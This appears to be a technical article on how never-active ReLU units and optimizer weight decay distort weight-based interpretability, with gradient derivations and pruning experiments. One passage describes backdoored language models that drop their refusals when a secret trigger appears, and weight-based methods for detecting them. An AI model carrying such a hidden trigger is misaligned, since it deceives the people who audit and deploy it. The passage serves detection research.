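# How the weights of never-active units distort weight-based interpretability

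## Reading a network from its weights, and units that never activate

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying it by a series of matrices, with a simple nonlinear function applied after each matrix except the last. The entries of the matrices are the network's weights. Training starts them at random values and adjusts them step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what computation the trained weights carry out. Most researchers in the field run the network on many inputs and study its activations, the intermediate values it computes. Weight-based interpretability studies the matrices themselves and relies less on activations, or not at all.

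Weight-based work usually assumes that the network uses all the weights in its matrices. This assumption can fail in networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because some units output zero on every training input. The weights of these units don't affect the network's output on those inputs, but they are stored in the same matrices as the weights that do. These never-active units are usually called dead neurons in the literature.

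A small example shows the problem. A layer has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and four ReLU units, and its weight matrix has the rows (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 2). The last two units also have a bias, a constant added to their sum, of −5. Their sums can never rise above 2 − 5 = −3, so the ReLU always returns zero and the last two rows have no effect on the output. An analyst who uses only the matrix to judge which input the layer amplifies more would find that a unit step along the first input produces a vector of length √5, about 2.24, and a unit step along the second produces one of length √8, about 2.83. The analyst would conclude that the layer responds mainly to the second input, but its output does not depend on the second input at all.

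### What a ReLU layer computes

Write x for the vector that enters the layer. A ReLU layer with m units computes

h = max(0, Wx + b), output = Vh

where W has one row per unit, b has one bias per unit, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. Row i of W, written wᵢ, holds the input weights of unit i. Column i of V, written vᵢ, holds its output weights. In the field's usual metaphor, the unit reads from the layer before it along wᵢ and writes along vᵢ. The number wᵢ · x + bᵢ is the unit's pre-activation, and the unit is active on x when that number is above zero. Spelled out unit by unit, the output is

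Vh = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₘvₘ

so each active unit adds its output weights to the result, scaled by its activation. A silent unit has hᵢ = 0 and adds nothing. If a unit is silent on every input in some set, anyone can delete wᵢ, bᵢ and vᵢ and the layer will still compute exactly the same function on that set. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, use this fact to shrink networks without altering what they compute.

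### What weight reading hopes to show

Singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece maps one input direction to one output direction, with a strength given by its singular value. The set of singular values is the weight spectrum. Researchers hope that the strongest pieces correspond to things a person can name. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, decomposed matrices from the image model CLIP and matched one leading direction to a cluster of reds ("red telephone", "scarlet reds") and another to winter scenes. Researchers also hope to separate what the network learned from what was random all along. A matrix of independent random entries, such as a typical layer before training, has a spectrum with a predictable shape and sharp edges. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes this shape, and *SETOL* (2025) applies it to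 deep networks. According to *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026), a few values detach from this random-looking bulk as learning proceeds, and these are associated with meaningful features. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) computes where the bulk should end and counts everything above that edge as signal. The edge is only approximate, because trained weights are not random Gaussian matrices.

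Virtual weights measure the direct connections between units in different layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, every layer takes its input from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its output back to it. Because the stream is a plain sum, multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of any later layer gives the direct connection between them (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). For unit i in an early layer and unit j in a later one, the virtual weight is wⱼ · vᵢ. A large positive value suggests that when unit i fires, it pushes unit j to fire too. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the hope of reading a network like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. A known obstacle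 is the interference weight, a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour and exists because many features share a narrow stream. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes this as a central issue in moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole model. Interference arises between live units, which activate on at least some training inputs, so it is a separate problem from units that never activate, though the two can look alike in a table of connection strengths.

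Parameter decomposition tries to split a network's weights into a sum of parts of which only a few matter on any one input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) break each matrix into subcomponents, which are rank-one matrices, each the product of a column vector and a row vector. An auxiliary network estimates the causal importance of every subcomponent on every input, from 0 if it can be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the output, to 1 if it can't. Training lowers these estimates while penalising any change in the output, including under removals that an adversarial search picks to do the most damage. On a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the team split 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of them ended up in use, and on average 205 mattered at any one position in a text. The team hopes that each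 is a piece of the algorithm that people can understand and change, and it did manage to edit by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions. The subcomponents plus a leftover term for each matrix must add up to the original weights, which in a ReLU network include the weights of units that never fire.

### Why read weights without data

Spectra and virtual weights can be computed from the weight matrices alone. Parameter decomposition explains the weights but runs the network on data to do so. Methods that need no data are attractive because recorded activations show only what the chosen inputs trigger.

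Backdoors make the best case for reading a network from its weights. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) notes that developers often release a model's weights but keep its training data private, so an outside auditor has no reason to include the trigger among the test inputs. Its example is a model that refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, separated triggered from ordinary prompts when the set contained 313 triggered prompts, but failed when it contained 10. The paper's method instead takes the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and monitors the top singular vectors of that difference. *Weight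 Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) also calls activation methods reactive because they depend on the test inputs, and cites backdoors built on cryptography that no polynomial-time search over inputs can set off.

The other arguments are more practical. Gentile and colleagues object that explanations drawn from activations inherit the dataset's biases. Collecting activations can also take a lot of data and compute. The usual way of comparing two models through their activations needs around 100 million paired tokens and tens of GPU-hours, according to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026). In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) complain that most recent work on transformers catalogues the features present in activations without explaining how the weights produce them.

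Weights alone also leave out information. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe features of language models from weights. Their descriptions match or beat activation-based ones for features that respond to particular tokens, the word fragments a language model takes as input. For features that depend on context, they found that weights alone can mislead. Even for token features, they also run the network and keep only the tokens that activate the feature. Pearce and colleagues replaced the nonlinearity, because functions like ReLU make it hard to trace a computation through the matrices.

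Silent units strengthen this objection because wᵢ and bᵢ alone do not determine whether unit i ever activates. A unit with the same weights and bias can be active on one set of inputs and silent on another. Someone who reads the weights without data or knowledge of the possible inputs therefore has no sure way to tell which rows to ignore.

### Silent on which inputs?

Researchers do not all mean the same inputs when they call a neuron dead. The third row of the small matrix above illustrates the difference. Its pre-activation is 2x₂ + b, where the second input x₂ lies between 0 and 1.

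- With a bias of −1 the unit fires whenever x₂ exceeds 0.5. A researcher who happens to test it only on smaller values will find it silent, although it fired often in training.
- With a bias of −1.9 it fires only above 0.95. If no training input goes that high, the unit is silent throughout training, yet a permitted input could still activate it.
- With the original bias of −5, no permitted input can.

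Studies of large models usually measure silence on probe data, the inputs on which a researcher records activations. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU, on more than 20 million tokens of varied text and labelled every unit that never fired as dead. They noted that such a unit might be impossible to activate, or might respond to a pattern so rare that their text did not contain it. The difference matters when reading weights, because training shaped the weights of a rare-pattern unit for a purpose, and discarding them would remove something the network learned.

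Much smaller samples can still be informative late enough in training. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) tested this by pausing training at step 50,000 of a million, identifying the units that were inactive on a single batch, and forcing them to zero for the rest of training. It found that at the very start of training, inactivity on one batch is weak evidence that the network can do without a unit, but it soon becomes strong evidence. The experiment measured the effect of removing units, so it does not prove that each one was inactive on all the training data.

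In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) call a unit inactive if it outputs zero on every training example, and dead if it becomes inactive and stays that way.

The strictest condition is that a unit never activates on any possible input, which requires a limit on what counts as possible. Unless all of a unit's input weights are zero, some vector will activate it, because moving far enough in the direction of wᵢ makes the pre-activation positive. Serra and colleagues therefore consider only valid inputs, such as images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and call a unit stably inactive if none of them activates it. In deeper layers the valid inputs are whatever the earlier layers can produce, so proving that a unit is stably inactive means solving an optimization problem over the whole network up to that point. They did this for image classifiers of up to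 two layers of 800 units, which are far smaller than a language model. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) uses a similarly strict definition that covers the network's entire input domain.

Here a never-active unit is a ReLU unit whose output is zero on every input the network receives in training. The definition uses training inputs because only they supply the gradient, which training uses to change each weight. A unit that was active for a while and then stopped activating permanently counts as never-active from that point on. Its weights may retain some of what it learned, unlike those of a unit that was inactive from the first step. An unusual input after training might still activate a never-active unit, and its leftover weights would then affect the network's computation. In practice few people can check every training input, so they use probe data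 instead, and a claim that a unit is never-active is usually an inference from a sample.

Smooth activation functions such as GELU, which the model of Bushnaq and colleagues uses, output a tiny but nonzero value when the pre-activation is strongly negative. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues handle such cases with a threshold, treating a unit as inactive if its output stays within, say, 0.01 of zero. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a part of the network as dead if it persistently receives both small gradients and small updates, so a unit can count as dead even if its output is never exactly zero.

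### How units fall silent

Some units are inactive from the start because their random initial weights and biases put every input below the activation threshold of zero. Others become inactive during training, when a single large update changes a unit's weights so much that no training input activates it. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues observed more dead units when they raised the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, or used smaller batches, which make the updates noisier. Units can also become inactive through slow drift. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes an extreme case, in which a network is trained on purely random labels and its biases decrease until almost no input activates any unit.

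Regularization, which pushes a network toward simpler or smaller weights, also contributes to dead units. One form, weight decay, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, separately from the gradient step. Another, L2 regularization, adds a penalty on squared weights to the loss, so the shrinkage passes through the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that stronger L2 regularization left more dead units in an image classifier. They suggest that it holds activations close to zero, where a small change is enough to deactivate a unit. The optimizer can also cause dead units, as Dewulf and colleagues found with Muon, a popular recent optimizer that can repeatedly give some rows of a matrix much smaller updates than others.

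In the image classifiers that Dufort-Labbé and colleagues trained, most of the units that went silent did so early in training, and very few became active again.

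## Why the weights of a never-active unit stop learning

Silent units rarely become active again because the ReLU that zeroes their output also zeroes the gradient to their input weights. Training changes a weight only if a small change in that weight would change the loss, and for a silent unit no small change does. In the four-unit layer described earlier, the third unit has input weights (0, 2) and a bias of −5, so its pre-activation never exceeds −3. Raising the 2 to 2.01 raises that maximum to −2.99, so the unit still outputs zero on every input and the loss stays the same. The gradient on that weight is therefore exactly zero, however large the network's errors are.

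### The gradient, term by term

Take a network with one hidden layer and a single number as its output:

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁ · x + b₁) + … + aₘ ReLU(wₘ · x + bₘ)

Unit k has input weights wₖ, bias bₖ and output weight aₖ, which is one number because the network has one output. For training example i, with input xᵢ and target yᵢ, write eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ for the error and zₖᵢ = wₖ · xᵢ + bₖ for the pre-activation. Let sₖᵢ be the slope of the ReLU at that point, which is 1 if zₖᵢ is positive and 0 if it is negative. If the loss is the average squared error over n examples, the chain rule gives

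gradient on aₖ = (2/n) Σᵢ eᵢ ReLU(zₖᵢ)

gradient on wₖ = (2/n) Σᵢ eᵢ aₖ sₖᵢ xᵢ

gradient on bₖ = (2/n) Σᵢ eᵢ aₖ sₖᵢ

When zₖᵢ is negative for every i, every term in the gradient sums is zero, because the activation is zero in the sum for aₖ and the slope is zero in the sums for wₖ and bₖ. So the gradient is exactly zero on every batch, not just on average. Optimizers that keep running averages of past gradients therefore average only zeros for such a unit.

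If an active unit's output weight aₖ is zero, its input weights get no gradient at first, but aₖ does, and once aₖ has changed, the input weights start to learn. A silent unit can't recover this way because none of its parameters gets a gradient.

The same result holds for losses other than squared error. Steinwart (2019), in *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations*, derives the gradients for any differentiable loss in a network with one hidden layer and one-dimensional inputs. He concludes that any training method built on gradient-descent steps "will never change the parameters of these neurons". He also covers pre-activations of exactly zero, where the ReLU has no derivative and the software must assign one. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two libraries he checked, both use zero, so a unit exactly at the threshold gets no gradient either.

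The result also holds for deep networks. In *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*, de Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025) write the output of a deep ReLU network as a sum over all paths from input to output, where a path contributes only if every unit along it is active. The gradient on a weight is a sum over the paths that run through that weight. Every path through a weight into or out of a silent unit also runs through the unit, so if the unit is silent on all the data, all those paths are inactive and the gradient is zero.

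### Frozen at the start, frozen later, or shrinking

Because the gradient is zero, the loss no longer affects the unit's weights. Their values then depend on when the unit stopped activating and on whether the optimizer shrinks weights regardless of the loss.

If the unit is silent from the first step and training uses no decay, its weights keep exactly their initial values. These are usually independent draws from a normal or uniform distribution, multiplied by a scaling factor. With a single input between 0 and 1 and biases that start at zero, about half of the units start silent, because every unit with a negative input weight is silent. With more inputs, a unit is less likely to start silent, because its weighted sum has to be negative on every training example.

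The example also shows that a block of rows from never-active units is close to a random matrix but not quite a fair sample of one. Each row was drawn at random, but the rows that training leaves unchanged are the ones that happened to point away from the data. With positive inputs and zero biases, their weights tend to be negative.

A unit that stops activating partway through training keeps the weights it had at that moment. Every gradient on its weight row wₖ is a weighted sum of training inputs that activated the unit, so under plain gradient descent the row equals its initial random values plus a combination of those inputs. The row can therefore contain real structure, some of it useful before the unit died and some of it left by the update that killed it. The row does not show that the unit has stopped working, but a very negative bias may be a hint. In the networks that stopped activating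 through bias drift in *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, the other weights did not decay to zero.

With weight decay the leftover values shrink, and they do so in a very orderly way. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, analyse a network of the form above, with one-dimensional inputs and an L2 penalty of strength λ on all parameters, biases included. They use gradient flow, an idealization in which training moves continuously instead of in steps. For a unit that starts out silent on every training input, the loss terms drop out and only the decay is left:

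aₖ(t) = e^(−λt) aₖ(0), (wₖ, bₖ)(t) = e^(−λt) (wₖ, bₖ)(0)

The paper calls the product of |aₖ| and the length of the vector (wₖ, bₖ) the unit's amplitude. It is a natural measure of strength because doubling the input weights and bias while halving the output weight changes neither the amplitude nor the function of a ReLU unit. Both factors fall as e^(−λt), so the amplitude falls as e^(−2λt). Every entry of (wₖ, bₖ) shrinks by the same factor, so the vector's direction never changes. The pre-activation also shrinks by that factor, so it stays negative and the unit stays inactive.

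In the same analysis, the directions of live units, by contrast, move and late in training gather into a few tight groups. Live units also lose a trace of their initialization that silent units keep. Xu and colleagues show that the difference between aₖ² and the squared length of (wₖ, bₖ) decays toward zero for every unit, so a unit whose amplitude settles at a positive value ends up with an output weight and an input vector of equal size. In a silent unit, the two shrink together and their ratio stays at its initial value. That ratio could in principle help identify silent units from the weights alone, at least in small networks like this one, where decay applies equally to every parameter.

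### How much survives under each optimizer

Real training takes discrete steps, and the rate of shrinkage depends on how the optimizer applies the decay. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), learning rate η and an L2 penalty of strength λ, each step changes a weight θ that has no loss gradient to θ − ηλθ. After T steps, a fraction (1 − ηλ)^T of the weight remains, which is very close to e^(−ηλT). This is the Xu result with t = ηT.

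Most language models train with a variant of Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014), which keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by roughly η · m/√v. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proposed AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from this adaptive step. For a silent unit, both averages stay at zero, so the adaptive step is zero and only the decay remains. In PyTorch's AdamW, the decay again multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, so AdamW leaves the same fraction of the weight as SGD.

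With η = 0.0003 and 100,000 steps, ηT is 30. A decay of λ = 0.1, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as the typical value for language models, leaves e^(−3), or 5% of the initial weight. The PyTorch default of λ = 0.01 leaves e^(−0.3), or 74%. The amplitude is the product of two factors that both shrink this way, so it falls to 0.25% of its initial value with λ = 0.1 and to 55% with λ = 0.01. Two ordinary settings can therefore leave dead rows of very different sizes in the weight matrix.

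Learning-rate schedules raise the surviving fraction. The exponent depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and a cosine schedule that falls from η to zero halves that sum, so λ = 0.1 would leave 22% instead of 5%. Decay also counts only after the unit goes silent. Loshchilov and Hutter found that the best value of λ gets smaller as the number of steps grows, so longer runs do not necessarily leave less.

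Published values of λ follow different conventions, so they need to be checked before being used in this formula. In the original AdamW paper, the decay per step is λ times a schedule multiplier, while PyTorch also multiplies by the base learning rate η. A PyTorch setting of λ = 0.1 with η = 0.0003 therefore corresponds to λ = 0.00003 in the paper's notation. Reading the PyTorch value as the paper's λ would change the prediction from 5% of the weight remaining after 100,000 steps to almost nothing remaining after a few dozen.

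Low-precision number formats can also stop weight decay. In the 16-bit format BF16, an update changes a weight only if it is on the order of 1/256 of the weight or more, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). A decay step of 0.00003 of the weight is more than a hundred times too small. Training code that keeps a more precise copy of the weights avoids this, but code that updates BF16 weights directly would round away every such step, leaving a silent unit's weights frozen even when λ is nonzero.

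When Adam is used with L2 regularization, the penalty is part of the loss, so its gradient λθ passes through Adam's adaptive scaling. A silent unit's weights receive no other gradient. At the first step, the bias-corrected m therefore equals λθ and the bias-corrected v equals (λθ)², which gives an update of η · λθ/|λθ|, a full step of size η toward zero. Because λ cancels, even a tiny penalty produces the full step. Kingma and Ba list this insensitivity to gradient scale among Adam's advantages, and for live weights it usually is one.

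An initial weight of 0.02 would reach zero in about 67 steps of size 0.0003. Later steps are somewhat shorter, because v still contains the larger penalty gradients from the beginning, but the weight shrinks by more than 90% within about 150 steps. AdamW with λ = 0.1 would need over 75,000 steps for the same reduction.

*Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks* (Yaguchi, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018) proves that when the loss gradient is zero, so that Adam receives only the penalty, a weight decays doubly exponentially, as O(exp(−2^t)), as long as it has not changed sign. It reaches a small size δ in on the order of log log(1/δ) steps, compared with log(1/δ) for SGD with or without momentum.

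The theorem is better at explaining why the weights collapse quickly than at predicting how quickly. Its proof works with weights above α/√(1−β₂), where α is the learning rate and β₂ = 0.999 is the decay rate of v. That floor is about 32 learning rates, or 0.03 at the paper's setting of α = 0.001, which is not far below the size of a typical initial weight. Adam's steps are also bounded by about one learning rate, so a weight can shrink at most linearly until it gets small. A numerical run suggests what happens below the floor: a weight that started at 0.2 shrank and then oscillated around 10⁻¹⁰. The practical conclusion still holds, because a weight that small is easy to tell apart from a working one. AdamW did not produce the collapse in the paper's experiments, which the paper attributes to AdamW's decay bypassing the adaptive scaling.

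Loshchilov and Hutter objected to L2 regularization in Adam because it regularizes weights with large past gradients too little. The weights of a silent unit are the opposite case, since they get no loss gradient and Adam divides the penalty's gradient only by that gradient's own past size.

The weights of a unit that goes silent late in training collapse more slowly, because v still includes the squares of old loss gradients and √v halves only about every 1,400 steps. If those gradients were a hundred times the penalty gradient, a weight starts out moving at 1% of full speed and takes a few thousand steps to collapse instead of a couple of hundred. This is still short compared with most training runs.

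The name "weight decay" in a configuration file does not determine which of these regimes applies, because common libraries implemented L2 regularization under that name, as Loshchilov and Hutter point out. Two training runs can both set weight decay, and the dead rows can be intact in one and zero in the other.

**SGD with momentum and L2.** Momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients, including the gradient of the L2 penalty. With a momentum factor of 0.9, the weights of a silent unit therefore shrink about ten times as fast as under plain SGD, so the exponent −ηλT becomes roughly −10ηλT. Yaguchi and colleagues prove a similar acceleration for a particular range of momentum values. The decay is still exponential, without the collapse seen in Adam.

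**Muon** computes its update from the gradient of a whole weight matrix, but the gradients of live units still don't affect the rows of dead ones. Let M be the running average of the gradient matrix, with one row per unit and singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ. Muon discards the singular values in Σ and updates the weights by −η UVᵀ. Since U = MVΣ⁻¹ (leaving out any singular values that are zero), row i of U is row i of M multiplied by VΣ⁻¹. If row i of M is zero, row i of U is therefore zero, and so is row i of the update.

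Dewulf and colleagues prove a more general bound for matrices with more rows than columns. If row i of M has length at most ε, row i of the update has length at most ε/σₙ, where σₙ is the smallest singular value of M. Setting ε to zero gives the exact result, that a zero row of M produces a zero row in the update. The same algebra applied to columns covers the unit's output weights.

In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ with repeated matrix multiplications. This approximation also preserves zero rows, because every term is either M or M multiplied on the right by another matrix. With its usual separate decay step, Muon therefore multiplies a never-active unit's weights by e^(−ηλT), just as AdamW does.

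### Leftover momentum

Only decay moves the weights of a unit that was silent from the start, because its gradient has always been zero. A unit that falls silent later still has old gradients in the optimizer's running averages, and these keep moving its weights for a while. *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (2026) describes this drift along stale gradients in its analysis of rare-word embeddings, which go many steps without a gradient.

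After a unit dies, Adam keeps moving its weights for a while because m, the running average of past gradients, takes time to decay. With the usual β₁ = 0.9, m shrinks by a tenth per step. If a weight was moving at a full learning rate per step when its unit died, the remaining steps add up to about 9 more learning rates. At η = 0.0003 that is 0.0027, roughly an eighth of a weight of 0.02, so the unit's final weights differ a little from its weights when it died. This drift rarely revives the unit, because the last gradients often pushed it below its threshold, and further movement in the same direction pushes it further down.

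Some variants of Muon can prolong the drift. U-NorMuon, which Dewulf and colleagues built while developing their own optimizer, divides each row of the update by the row's size, so all rows move equally. A zero row stays at zero because a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. But a row that holds only fading momentum gets scaled back up to full size, and the unit can keep moving in a stale direction until the leftover momentum is about as small as that constant.

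### Units that come back

Steinwart's conclusion that the parameters never change again holds for a first hidden layer, whose inputs are the data itself. In deeper layers, the input xᵢ comes from earlier layers, which keep learning. If the second input to the unit with weights (0, 2) and bias −5 grows during training to 2.6 on some example, the pre-activation becomes 0.2 and the unit receives a gradient again, even though its own weights haven't changed. This may explain the few revivals that Dufort-Labbé and colleagues saw.

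Decay can also make a never-active unit fire if it applies to the weights but not the bias, as in many training recipes. For example, a unit with a bias of 0.5 and weighted sums wₖ · x between −2 and −1 over the training data has pre-activations between −1.5 and −0.5, so it doesn't fire. Once decay has shrunk the weights to less than half their original size, the largest sum is above −0.5, so its pre-activation is positive and the unit fires. With AdamW at η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, this takes about 23,000 steps. A unit with a zero or negative bias can't become active this way. The persistence result of Xu and colleagues is not affected, because their penalty shrinks the biases along with everything else.

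### Never active and rarely active

The most important limit concerns units that are active only very rarely. Under SGD, a single activation in a long run moves a weight by only η times one gradient, so the row still looks like its initial values. Under Adam, a single activation has a much larger effect.

Suppose a unit has been silent so long that m and v are both practically zero, and then one gradient g arrives. The new averages are m = (1 − β₁)g and v = (1 − β₂)g². The weight moves by

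η · (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) = η · 0.1/0.0316 ≈ 3.2η

and g has dropped out. Kingma and Ba give this same expression as the largest step that Adam can take, reached only when every earlier gradient was zero. The weight then keeps moving on the following steps although no new gradient arrives. Each step is smaller than the one before by a factor of β₁/√β₂ ≈ 0.90, and the whole series adds up to

3.16η / (1 − 0.9004) ≈ 32η

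The sum is finite because m decays faster than √v. More generally, a theorem in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) shows that for fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁² < β₂, the expected sum stays bounded no matter how rare the gradients are.

At η = 0.0003, 32 learning rates come to about 0.0095, roughly half of a weight of 0.02, so two or three activations that move the weight in the same direction are enough to overwrite its initial value. The size of g cancels separately for each weight, so one activation changes all of the unit's input weights by the same amount. The changes have either the same signs as the inputs that caused the activation or all the opposite signs.

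When a unit activates more often, each activation moves its weights less, because v has not yet decayed from the previous gradient. For gradients of equal size at regular intervals, the total movement per activation is as follows.

| Steps between activations | Movement per activation | Activations in 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1η | 100,000 |
| 100 | 10η | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 25η | 100 |
| 10,000 | 32η | 10 |

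Even in the last row, ten activations in the same direction would move a weight by 320 learning rates, or almost 0.1.

The calculation doesn't hold for extremely small gradients, because Adam adds a constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, to √v. When ε is much larger than √v, the movement is proportional to the gradient. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* gives the step as about η|g|/ε in this case, which it describes as rare for the reinforcement-learning runs it studies. It may be more common for a unit that fires on one token in a huge batch, since averaging the loss over the batch divides that token's gradient by the number of tokens. An isolated gradient of 10⁻⁷ moves a weight by about 8 times the learning rate in total, and one of 10⁻⁸ by about 1 times the learning rate.

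Muon behaves more like SGD in this respect. It does not rescale each weight by its own gradient history, and the bound of Dewulf and colleagues implies that a row with small gradients gets a small update unless the gradient matrix is close to losing rank. A rarely active unit in a Muon-trained network can therefore keep most of its initial row, which it would have lost under AdamW.

The rare-pattern units that Voita and colleagues could not rule out may well be of this kind. In a model that trains on a million tokens per step, a unit that fires on one token in a billion activates about once every 1,000 steps, or about 100 times over the run, and AdamW will usually have replaced its initial weights with learned ones. Such a unit has a 98% chance of never firing on a sample of 20 million tokens, which is about the size of the sample Voita and colleagues used.

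## Training experiments that tracked the weights of inactive units

In 2018 two research groups independently noticed that image classifiers often finished training with many units whose weights had shrunk to almost nothing, although nobody had tried to make the networks smaller. Yaguchi and colleagues reported this for networks trained with Adam and an L2 penalty. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) studied it over many more training runs in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Both groups mainly wanted to know how much of a network they could delete, and neither examined what the leftover weights contained. But they varied the optimizer and the regularization separately, so their results help check the decay rules derived above.

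### Collapse under Adam with an L2 penalty

Yaguchi and colleagues trained their main network, which had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units, to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST. Training ran for 100 epochs (passes through the data) with Adam, an L2 penalty of 0.0005, and a learning rate that started at 0.001 and halved every 25 epochs. In such a network, a typical unit's input weight vector starts with a length of about 1. The researchers counted a vector as collapsed if its final length was below 10⁻¹⁵, and 70% of the vectors collapsed.

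No vectors collapsed when the network was trained with momentum SGD instead of Adam, or with Adam and no L2 penalty. All three networks reached a validation accuracy of about 98.4%, so losing 700 units did not measurably reduce accuracy. With RMSprop, which rescales its steps much as Adam does, 65% of vectors collapsed. With Adagrad, none did. Adagrad scales its steps down using the sum of all squared gradients since the start of training, so large early gradients continue to shrink later steps. These results fit the explanation that vectors collapse because Adam scales up the penalty's gradient once the loss gradient has gone.

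The distribution of weight vector lengths has two peaks, one for the working units and one near zero for the collapsed ones. To test whether the missing gradient caused the collapse, the group switched to leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative pre-activations by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero, so units below the threshold still receive some gradient. As the slope increased, the lower peak moved up toward the working units. But the gradient doesn't have to be exactly zero for the collapse to happen. With the exponential linear unit, which flattens out smoothly for negative inputs, 77% of the vectors collapsed.

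Few if any of the 700 collapsed units can have been inactive from the start of training. The network used batch normalization, which recenters and rescales each unit's pre-activation over the current batch. While the learned offset is still zero, about half of a unit's pre-activations are positive, so the unit fires on some images. The collapse therefore erased whatever the units had learned while they were active.

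The group also trained a larger convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, and deleted the collapsed weights. They could remove 53% of the parameters after training with Adam, but none after training with AdamW or momentum SGD. The threshold for collapse is so strict that a network could contain thousands of silent units and still score 0%. To meet it, a weight must shrink by a factor of 10¹⁵, which takes about 35 successive drops by a factor of e. AdamW at common language-model settings produces about three such drops in 100,000 steps.

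### Counting silence and shrinkage separately

Mehta and colleagues measured activations as well as weights, so their experiments are more informative about never-active units. They trained a network with seven convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The counterpart of a unit in a convolutional network is a filter, a small block of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. The seven layers had 1,856 filters in total.

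They counted a filter as silent if its output never exceeded 10⁻¹² at any position in any training image. They also checked the filter's scale, a number by which batch normalization multiplies the filter's output before adding the offset. The scale starts at 1, and they counted it as shrunken if it ended below 0.001. The CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs, include these:

| Optimizer and regularization | Silent filters | Shrunken scale | Test error |
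|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, none | 3% | 0% | 11.0% |
| Adam, L2 of 0.000001 | 24% | 24% | 10.9% |
| Adam, L2 of 0.00001 | 48% | 48% | 10.7% |
| Adam, L2 of 0.0001 | 71% | 70% | 10.5% |
| Adam, weight decay of 0.0001 | 40% | 40% | 11.2% |
| Momentum SGD, L2 of 0.0001 | 0% | 0% | 11.8% |
| Momentum SGD, L2 of 0.001 | 27% | 27% | 21.8% |

The run with Adam and no regularization matters most for weight reading. About 3% of the filters (roughly 56) never activated on any training image, but none had a shrunken scale, so a check of scales alone would have missed them all. With no penalty, nothing pulled their weights toward zero after they stopped activating. As in the MNIST network, batch normalization makes it unlikely that any filter was inactive from the start, so these filters probably kept roughly the weights they had when they stopped activating, rather than their random initial values.

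This evidence is limited. Mehta and colleagues write that there is no sparsity without regularization, and apart from these few filters, their results support this. On CIFAR-100, the same setup produced 0% silent filters. The paper also reports only the scale, not the filters' own weights, so the freezing is inferred from the gradient argument.

Their supplementary results include a second, larger case. AMSGrad is a variant of Adam that divides by the largest running average so far, so old gradients keep slowing the shrinkage. With an L2 penalty of 0.0001 on CIFAR-100, it left 20% of filters silent but only 13% with a shrunken scale. At least 7% of the filters, about 130, were therefore silent with a scale still above the threshold, despite the penalty.

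Setting the inactive filters to zero did not change the test error, as the definition of a silent unit predicts. This confirms that the thresholds were not catching filters that did useful work. When the group used the scale alone to choose which filters to delete, the error barely changed. With Adam and an L2 penalty of 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, they removed 90% of the convolutional parameters and the error stayed at 10.5%. With a penalty ten times stronger, the error rose from 13.1% to 13.5%, so a few of the deleted filters still contributed a little.

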